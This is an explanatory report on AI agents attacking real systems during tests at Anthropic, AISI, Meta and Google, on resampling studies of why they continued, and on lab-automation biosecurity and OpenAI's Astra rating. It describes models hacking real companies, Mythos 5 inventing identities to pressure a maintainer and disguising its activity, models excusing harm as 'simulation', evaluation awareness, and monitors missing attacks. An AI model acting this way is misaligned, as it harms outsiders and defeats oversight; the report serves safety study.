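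Axios corrected its story *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* because the models hadn't escaped their test environments, which were already connected to the internet. In the three incidents reported in July, the models used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed until Anthropic contacted them. The hacking skills these models had shown in simulations therefore worked on real companies, at least poorly protected ones.

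After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

### AISI, Meta and Google

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a test. In this case the internet access was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters turned off, to see what they can do.

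Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI examined 122 runs by seven models and found 19 actions outside the intended scope of the test. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, invented online identities and pressed one of them to accept malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI said it wasn't aware of any real-world harm, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

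AISI had made mistakes too. It had set up some tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and it hadn't told the models not to manipulate people. According to Cyber Daily, it hadn't been clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. But in some runs the agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

Meta disclosed in August that a testing error had given one of its models internet access, and that the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company. In September, *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during tests.

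Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's founding chief executive, told Scientific American that people were lumping together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. He said the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

### How Anthropic changed its account

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. (The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks.) On this account, the models had been misinformed, and it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic was also encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

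A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems. In the September assessment, Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

The assessment calls the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning is the selective reading of evidence, which Anthropic also saw in Fable 5's price-fixing. Recklessness is a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. The two can occur separately. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It almost never checked whether it had permission.

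Anthropic studied these problems in depth in three of the incidents, leaving out the early Opus 4.6. Its clearest evidence of biased reasoning comes from Mythos 5. The researchers showed each piece of output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly done so for only 1%. When real security scanners installed its package, for instance, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

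The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the separate copies saw the evidence without the earlier statement that there was no internet access. A model that has been told this can reasonably take some signs of the real internet for parts of a simulation, but enough evidence should outweigh the statement. Suppose a model starts by thinking that a simulation is a thousand times likelier than the real internet, and each piece of evidence is twice as likely on the real internet. Ten independent pieces would bring the odds to about even, and twenty would make the real internet about a thousand times likelier. The actual evidence wasn't fully independent, since a good simulation would get many details right at once.

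Mythos 5 instead became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about this. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero.

The model's answers also depended on who was supposed to read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note. In one exchange it gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%.

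Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated for 234 actions, and for 19% of these the tools found an internal signal that the environment was real. This might mean that the written reasoning left out doubt present in the model's internal activity. However, these tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the results as weak evidence.

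### Changing the evidence and running the model again

A model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, so Anthropic also used resampling, which tests what the behaviour depends on. Researchers go back to a chosen point in a transcript, change something the model had seen, and have the model continue many times. If a harmful action becomes much rarer, what they changed probably influenced it.

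| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real 88% of the time, up from 11%, but still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, as before |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the host was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative 22% of the time |
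| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was a long-established business | It acted against the target 67% of the time, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access wasn't permitted | It acted against the target 23% of the time, almost always only reading information |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an instruction prohibiting access | It stopped completely |
| Internal research model | Nothing | It backed off within ten actions 5.5% of the time |
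| Internal research model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictional one | It never backed off |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real | It always backed off |

The models seem to have had different faults. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more proof did not change its behavior, but it did respond to evidence that it lacked permission. Mythos 5 identified hints that the internet was real but carried on. Only an unambiguous statement stopped it from using the original route.

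The result for the internal research model undermines one of Anthropic's main reasons for optimism in July. The model stopped by itself, but it usually didn't when Anthropic replayed the same moment. If each further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were closely related, it might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

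Resampling also showed that an instruction can quickly lose its effect. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope immediately before a harmful action, it stopped 90% of the time. It stopped 55% of the time when one turn of its own activity separated the reminder from the action, and 40% of the time when three turns did. Its original run had nearly 1,900 actions, so a warning given only at the start might have had little influence by the end.

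A working way to quit might have prevented two of the incidents. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model did so every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit on its own, then tried seven more times, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working.

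A resampled run in these experiments starts with everything the model had already done, so some of the bad behaviour may be a continuation of what is in the transcript. In the longer reruns, another Claude model also invented the replies from the outside world. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Repeating the incidents in simulation

Anthropic also built new simulated tests that began from scratch. In one, a model could capture the flag only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted severely harmful actions, such as planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

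The two newer models took a harmful action in about 30% of runs, much less often than Mythos 5 but more often than Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%). Because Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 had both attacked real systems, a rate of about 30% is hardly reassuring. It is also not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the task was impossible to complete honestly.

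A second test shows a clearer improvement. It gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they couldn't finish without probing or crossing a sandbox's boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models in every replication, but in its own results for this test, Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate of 70%. The problem therefore extends beyond Mythos 5 and beyond tasks that ask a model to hack.

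### Operational failure or misalignment?

Much of the evidence fits Anthropic's July account. The testers gave Claude false information, set no boundaries, and then asked it to break into something. Two of the models would have quit if the test had allowed it, and Opus 4.7 stopped when instructed to. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American. She worries that calling this "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind it.

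Mythos 5's behaviour is much harder to explain this way. The model searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number so that it could open an account, which should have suggested to it that it had left the exercise. A false belief about the internet also can't explain what it did at AISI, where the internet access was intentional.

According to Scientific American, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. After someone challenged it, Mythos 5 considered returning under a new identity. In October, AISI classed the episode as an alignment failure in a follow-up post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

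It isn't safe to assume that a model will leave people alone once it knows they are real. Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it knew was real. In Anthropic's reruns, a plain statement about the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package, but Anthropic placed that statement just before the harmful step, where reminders worked best.

OpenAI's agents also detected that they had gone outside their task. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour at several developers suggests the problem is hard to fix, since these companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

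Evidence from training also supports the misalignment account. Anthropic had developed impossible training tasks that rewarded a model for accepting failure. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. In a later experiment, adding more of this kind of training reduced biased reasoning, and Anthropic now calls leaving it out a mistake. In another experiment, the company deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. That version attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the production models did.

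The September account is more convincing overall. A properly sealed environment would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, so the operational failure was real. But that failure explains only how the models reached outsiders, not why Mythos 5 kept going. Sealing also isn't an option for an agent that runs a shop or maintains software, because its job requires internet access.

No outside group has yet confirmed what happened. METR has an agreement to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and Anthropic staff, but it doesn't appear to have published any findings by early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate review written for METR in October, isn't an independent check on the incidents because it was based only on an internal Anthropic report, without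 that wider access.

### When a model suspects a test

Every severely harmful run in Anthropic's flag-capturing simulation had something in common. The model's reasoning described at least part of the situation as fake. This was correct, which makes the results difficult to interpret. A model's rate of harmful behaviour can be written as

P(thinks it's fake) × P(harm if it thinks so) + P(thinks it's real) × P(harm if it thinks so)

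Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model judges a test to be fake in 60% of runs, and does harm in half of those runs but in no others. It would do harm in 30% of test runs. If it mistook the real world for a simulation only 2% of the time, it would do harm in 1% of real runs. But when Anthropic replayed the internal research model's attempt to work out where it was, the model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time. At that rate, the model in the example would do harm in about 38% of real runs, more than in the test.

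How developers train models may be part of the cause. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that guesses "simulation" whenever it is unsure will usually be right during training. In a small number of training runs, Mythos 5 also used this guess to excuse its conduct, such as paying with a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was in a sandbox. Even a correct guess is worrying if the model learns that guessing "simulation" makes anything acceptable.

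A model that suspects it is being tested can also look better than it is. A model that thinks someone is grading its honesty has a reason to behave, as Fable 5.2 did when a prompt mentioned a benchmark. Anthropic warns that as models become more capable, they may recognise evaluations and behave better only during them. If a newer model does less harm in a test, the rate of harm alone can't show whether it has become safer or better at recognising the test.

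In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed studying an AI in a simulated world before letting it act in the real one, and asked whether it might try to act in the real world during the test. He argued that an agent with goals in the real world may try to manipulate the people running the simulation, while an agent whose goals concern only the simulation has no reason to act outside it unless doing so helps achieve those goals.

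OpenAI's incident fits that exception well. The agents had a narrow goal inside a test, and they attacked a real company because they thought doing so would help them achieve that goal. Hibbard's solution also assumes that designers can specify which world a goal refers to. Today's developers can't do this reliably with a language model, and a prompt containing only an instruction to find a flag doesn't specify where the search should end.

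### Sealing, instructions and monitoring

A sandbox limits harm only while it stays sealed, and none of these tests had a reliable second barrier. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation, partly by having the model try to escape under close supervision. It also asks them to confirm that every task has a solution. This matters because agents had impossible tasks or missing targets in OpenAI's incident, several of Anthropic's and some of AISI's runs.

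Anthropic has also changed the wording of its prompts. "You do not have internet access" describes the environment, so if it is false, the model has no rule to follow. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has left a connection open. The resampling results suggest that such an instruction would help, but that testers can't rely on it throughout a long run.

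The remaining protection is a monitor that can stop a run. Hibbard recommended that people look at a simulation only after it had finished, so that the AI could not bargain with them. That would have been a serious mistake in these tests. Anthropic's runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time to intervene.

What a model writes can also mislead monitors. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was hidden. Hiding the reasoning wouldn't always help, though, because the same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. Testers may therefore need one monitor that reads the model's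 reasoning and another that sees only its actions. Anthropic's newer monitors, which it built to block escapes, caught these incidents reliably, but the company already knew what they had to find.

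## Agents that run laboratory experiments

An AI agent needs people or machines to handle the liquids in a laboratory experiment. In an automated laboratory, robots carry trays of samples between machines that dispense, heat, mix and measure, while software controls the timing. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers use over the internet.

*What is an autonomous lab?*, by Ginkgo Bioworks, which builds such laboratories, distinguishes automation from autonomy. With ordinary automation, somebody has to specify steps as small as moving a pipette tip. In an autonomous laboratory, a scientist can ask how an enzyme behaves under certain conditions, and software works out the steps.

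An agent usually directs the laboratory in a loop. It proposes a batch of experiments, and an ordinary program checks that the equipment can do them. Robots carry them out, and the agent uses the measurements to plan the next batch. SIMA 2 practised in a similar loop, but in a game, where a failed attempt wastes almost nothing. In a laboratory, each attempt uses up materials and can take a day.

### Coscientist

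*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, one of the first language-model agents to run real chemistry experiments. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it around OpenAI's GPT-4. The model could use four commands to search the web, run calculations, look up instrument manuals and start experiments.

Some of its six tasks involved only planning, such as working out how to make aspirin. In others, it controlled real equipment. It directed a robot to colour every other row of a tray. In another task, after a hint about how colours absorb light, it used light measurements to work out which wells held red, yellow and blue liquid.

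In the hardest task, Coscientist had to carry out two standard reactions using a tray of ingredients. It read about the reactions online, chose the ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. The program failed because of a wrong command for the heating device, which Coscientist corrected after consulting the manual. Both reactions produced the intended compounds, though people still moved the trays by hand.

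Boiko and colleagues also tested whether the agent could learn from results, using published tables of reaction yields instead of new experiments. On each of up to 20 turns, it chose a set of conditions and got this score:

(yield − average yield) ÷ (best yield − average yield)

Random choices would score about zero, and the best conditions would score 1. Coscientist's scores rose as it went along, and it did better than a standard optimisation program. GPT-4 may have seen the tables in training, though the team argues that the model's first guesses would have been better if it had.

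*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports a dual-use test in which the agent was given 11 requests to make illegal drugs or chemical weapons. For four of the 11, the agent produced a plan and tried to look up how to carry it out. The researchers didn't carry out or check any of the plans in a laboratory.

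With only 11 requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 69%. How the agent refused is more informative than this rate. It refused two requests immediately, and five others only after it learned more about the substance from a web search. These refusals therefore depended on the agent recognising what it had been asked to make, and the team expected it to do worse with unfamiliar compounds.

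The team held back the full code and prompts until the United States had developed rules for scientific uses of AI, but released a simpler version. Withholding the full version probably did not delay others much, since the method needed only a commercial model and well-documented equipment.

### GPT-5 and the cost of making proteins

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks tried the same approach on a much larger scale, using an agent running on GPT-5 to look for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. This method mixes DNA, an extract containing the machinery of broken-up cells, and dozens of other ingredients. Researchers use it to test new proteins quickly, but the mixture is expensive and hard to improve by intuition.

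*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes six rounds of experiments over six months. GPT-5 filled in a digital form for each plastic plate, specifying 78 mixtures with four copies of each. Ginkgo's robots prepared the mixtures, left them for about 20 hours and measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote laboratory notes and designed the next round.

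OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a total of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues report the same total, but count 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in the six rounds. The larger total may include follow-up tests.

The benchmark was a recipe from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. Multiplying the published cost per gram by the yield gives the cost per litre of the new recipe:

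| | Benchmark | Best GPT-5 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 |
| Protein per litre | 2.39 g | 3.04 g |
| Cost per litre of mixture | $1,676 | about $1,283 |

The cost per gram fell by 40% because each litre produced more protein and was cheaper to make. However, only about a sixth of the saving per litre came from the ingredients that GPT-5 was adjusting. The rest came from using less cell extract and DNA than the benchmark, and the robots added a fixed amount of both to every well. With the benchmark's amounts, the new recipe would have cost about $530 per gram, a saving of 24%, assuming the same yield. That is still a good result, and the recipe may be the reason that less extract produced more protein.

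People also contributed more than the word "autonomous" suggests. They wrote all the robots' programs, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and changed some of the stock solutions after GPT-5 reported inconsistent results in its notes. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, after the staff had improved the DNA and the cell extract and had given GPT-5 a computer, internet access and the benchmark paper. It isn't possible to tell how much each change helped. The 40% figure comes from measurements in small tubes that people filled by hand, because the mixtures make much more protein in tubes than in the robots' plates.

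GPT-5 showed scientific judgment when it suggested, before it had access to the benchmark paper, several of the cheap ingredients that had made the benchmark possible. Jewett told Scientific American, in *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, that the result was "a pretty big deal". But the project optimised the recipe for one protein. When the team tried one of the new recipes on twelve others, it made only six in amounts large enough to see with a standard test.

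### Laboratories since then

*Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, June 2026) introduced AutoLabs, which turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot. Ginkgo's staff had done this step themselves.

AutoDNA, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, went further in November. Its agents search the literature, choose ingredients, write the instrument code, analyse the results and revise the plan. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) reports that, in one demonstration, the system used 11,382 hardware operations to store digital information in DNA and read it back correctly. If a single failure had been enough to ruin the run, the equipment could have failed in no more than about one in 16,000 operations for the run to have an even chance of success.

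Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that humans built and configured AutoDNA, prepared its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some results. The demonstrations also didn't involve living cells or animals.

An agent that misreads its measurements can produce wrong conclusions as fast as correct ones. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) describes A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory whose 2023 paper in *Nature* later needed a correction.

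### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

Most research on harmful uses of AI in biology measures how much AI helps untrained people. The amount of help depends heavily on whether they work at a computer or a laboratory bench.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that, on biology tasks done at a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them.

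The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found similar effects. The 4.7-fold increase in the odds of writing a feasible protocol, mentioned earlier, comes from the institute's work. On questions about how to fix experiments that had gone wrong, experts scored 44% and the best models scored a little over 80%. By mid-2025, models could also beat experts at diagnosing problems from photographs.

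Hands-on work is different. In the laboratory trial mentioned earlier, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work out for themselves how to do a series of tasks resembling steps in making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the leading models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

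Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what a healthy sample or a careful technique looks like.

So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate stages, and more people in the AI group than in the other group reached 21 of them. With all the tasks combined, AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

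The usual explanation for the weak effect is a lack of tacit skill, the practical know-how people learn by doing. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that bad advice also contributed. They reread the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one task, which required choosing the right materials and method before starting bench work. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who started this task as having asked for the right materials, but many had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

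Of the people who started, 48% got the plan right, and 41% of those carried it out. If AI had given everyone the right plan and the same share had then succeeded in the laboratory, the overall success rate would have doubled from 20% to 41%. This is probably an overestimate, because the people who recognized good advice may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, planning is the part that models are fixing. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back.

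Some evidence also suggests that AI can help with hands-on laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But more motivated participants may have used the model more, and Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success in the task where they looked for one. A trial with late-2026 models would be much more useful than further argument about the 2025 trial.

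### The physical barrier, and how robots could lower it

Someone who wants to do harm in a laboratory needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a plan. Hong and colleagues gave participants the materials and equipment, and most still failed. A real attacker would also have to obtain both without attracting attention.

People disagree about how much protection the lack of skill provides. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the view that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that biosecurity experts rely too much on this barrier, since some forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives some support to both views. Very few people completed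 the whole sequence, but more than half of those without AI grew cells, which the trial's designers had expected to be hard for beginners.

Automated laboratories could supply the manual skill that some users of AI lack. Robots can already do tasks such as pipetting, and customers of a cloud laboratory can use its robots without owning any. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply once people can combine AI with tools that automate laboratory work. In the task that Rodriguez and colleagues studied, a good model could fix the plan and a good robot could fix the execution, but neither alone would have raised the success rate above about half.

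AutoDNA is a reason for concern, but nobody has shown that it works for a novice with harmful aims. Turner notes that the AutoDNA paper doesn't measure how much the system would help a novice. The system relied on the expertise of the specialists who built and maintained it.

A cloud laboratory can make misuse harder than it is for someone working alone and unobserved, because the laboratory's owner decides what to stock, sees every order and can refuse one. For this reason, Boiko and colleagues considered monitored cloud laboratories safer than equipment that people merely connect to the internet. Capable robots that anyone can buy and run privately probably add more risk than a laboratory with an attentive owner.

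### Checks before the robots start

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is not enough to prevent misuse. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested. The safeguards are improving, though. An expert needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later.

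A laboratory and its suppliers can add their own checks. For example, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences and refuse any that match. In one demanding test, researchers in Beijing found gaps that AI agents could exploit in a widely used screening tool, according to 沈 (2026), in *敲响警钟*.

Validation is the best-tested check, at least for catching mistakes. In the GPT-5 project, a program rejected any plate with missing controls, unavailable ingredients or impossible volumes. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because some always failed. Only two of the 480 plates that ran had serious design flaws, which the team didn't discover until afterwards. In one, GPT-5 overrode a fixed volume to make room for other ingredients, and the wells received too much liquid. In the other, it converted units incorrectly, and every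 well contained nothing but sugars.

AutoDNA tests its instrument code in a simulation first, which can catch errors such as taking a measurement before the sample is in place. Neither kind of validation checks whether the experiment should be done at all, so a dangerous experiment with the correct volumes would pass. Turner quotes the computer scientist James Zou, who wrote that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity".

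However, GPT-5's form limited what it could make, because it could choose only from a list of ingredients. It could suggest others in its notes, but staff decided what to buy. The team designed the form this way for practical reasons, but a short list of permitted ingredients also strongly restricts what an agent can do, even if the model misunderstands its instructions or somebody has tricked it.

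Asking a second AI model to review the designs looks less promising. In the first three rounds, another model graded GPT-5's proposals, but some of the best recipes came from designs with low grades. That model graded scientific merit rather than danger, so a reviewer that looks only for danger might do better.

Laboratories could also identify their customers, and Turner recommends controlling access and recording who authorised each experiment. Agents complicate this, because a laboratory might verify that an account belongs to a university when the request comes from a thief with a stolen password or from instructions hidden in a document the agent read. There seems to be no public test of how often a cloud laboratory would notice such a request.

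Many people also recommend human approval, but hardly anyone has measured it. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks criticised AutoDNA because a person can set up an operation and then lose track of it. Haibo Chen, one of its developers, replied that the laboratory would need explicit authorisation steps and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

Approving every detail isn't realistic. Spending one minute on each of GPT-5's 29,527 mixtures would take a person twelve working weeks. Approving the aim of each round, the list of ingredients and any change to that list would take a few hours and would probably catch more problems, because a reviewer who has to approve thousands of mixtures stops reading them carefully. Turner argues that testers should give agents access to a complete laboratory system and see whether its screening catches prohibited experiments before they run, which would also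 show whether these checks work together.

### Slower than software, but harder to undo

Laboratory work is slow, which makes these checks much more practical than they would be for a hacking agent. GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a simulated company network in about the time one of GPT-5's plates spent incubating. A laboratory manager can review a plan overnight without delaying the work much. An agent also can't copy itself into a second laboratory, and it needs someone to deliver its ingredients. Failed attempts use up supplies, so an attacker can't simply retry thousands of times.

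Agents can recover from mistakes by retrying, but in a laboratory that may not be possible. If an agent uses up the last of a patient's tissue sample or leaks a toxic gas, nobody can undo it. Software can do permanent damage too, such as when a company's secret data is stolen, but digital systems usually have more ways to return to an earlier state, such as restoring a deleted folder from a backup.

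Laboratory errors can also go unnoticed. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination and mixed-up samples among the typical problems. When Coscientist sent a caffeine sample to a cloud laboratory, the instrument injected an air bubble with the sample. The bubble did no harm, but an agent that accepts a bad measurement will base its next experiments on it.

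In the cybersecurity incidents, Mythos 5 attacked real systems while treating them as part of an exercise. A laboratory agent with the same tendency could mistake a real experiment for a simulation if the laboratory simulates each experiment before running it, because the two will look very similar to the agent. Nobody seems to have reported such a case. A laboratory can guard against this mistake by having a person switch the equipment from simulation to real operation, using a control that the agent can't reach.

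## How test results are turned into decisions about access

The developer of an AI model usually decides first who may use it. A person who later switches a laboratory's robots from simulation to real operation decides what an agent using that model may act on. These decisions address different dangers. A developer doesn't know most of its customers, so misuse is a major concern. A hospital that runs an agent on its own network mostly trusts its staff, and worries more about mistakes, misaligned action and instructions hidden in documents. Even a hospital that the developer wants as a customer may have good reasons not to let the agent change patient records.

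### Capability thresholds

Several large developers publish frameworks that link test results to precautions. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer commits to adding safeguards before going further, or to stopping.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A vending-machine cartel would do far less harm than that. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, so persuasive skill like Cicero's doesn't count towards a rating.

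Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. For cybersecurity, they come to this:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice | Without human help, develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
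| What OpenAI requires | Strong security for the model, plus safeguards before outside release and large-scale internal use | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could get from it. It sets scores for its automated tests in advance, and a model that reaches one may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and can ask for deeper tests. The company's leaders make the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees them.

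A score alone doesn't determine the rating, which is probably wise because models soon get full marks on any fixed test. But outsiders can check a score much more easily than a committee's judgment.

The wording of the thresholds also leaves a lot to judgment. Both cyber thresholds refer to "hardened" targets, a word that AISI and Irregular may have used differently. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, adds that the standard keeps changing, since a capability that is advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice later.

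OpenAI has a partial answer to the problem of choosing a baseline for marginal risk. When it decides which dangers to track, it compares them with what people could do using the tools of 2021, so a series of improvements can't go untracked just because each one is small. However, another clause takes rivals' current models into account. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

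### How OpenAI rated Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that got through a well-protected browser and took control of the computer when someone opened a web page.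 It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

These were attacks on real software, so they are better evidence for the rating than a score on a simulated network. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover only a few. Given this doubt, OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious rating.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, while smaller-scale work continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August and released Astra to the public on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

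In its 2025 framework, OpenAI also said that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting it. OpenAI therefore already had a Critical model it wanted to release while it was still working out its standard for such models. The standard may be good, but nobody outside OpenAI could compare the decision with a rule fixed in advance.

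The safeguards had improved. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. In a simulation inspired by the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while Sol did so in 56% of tests.

A refusal rate of 91.5% still gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also watches for suspicious accounts and makes the model stricter with them.

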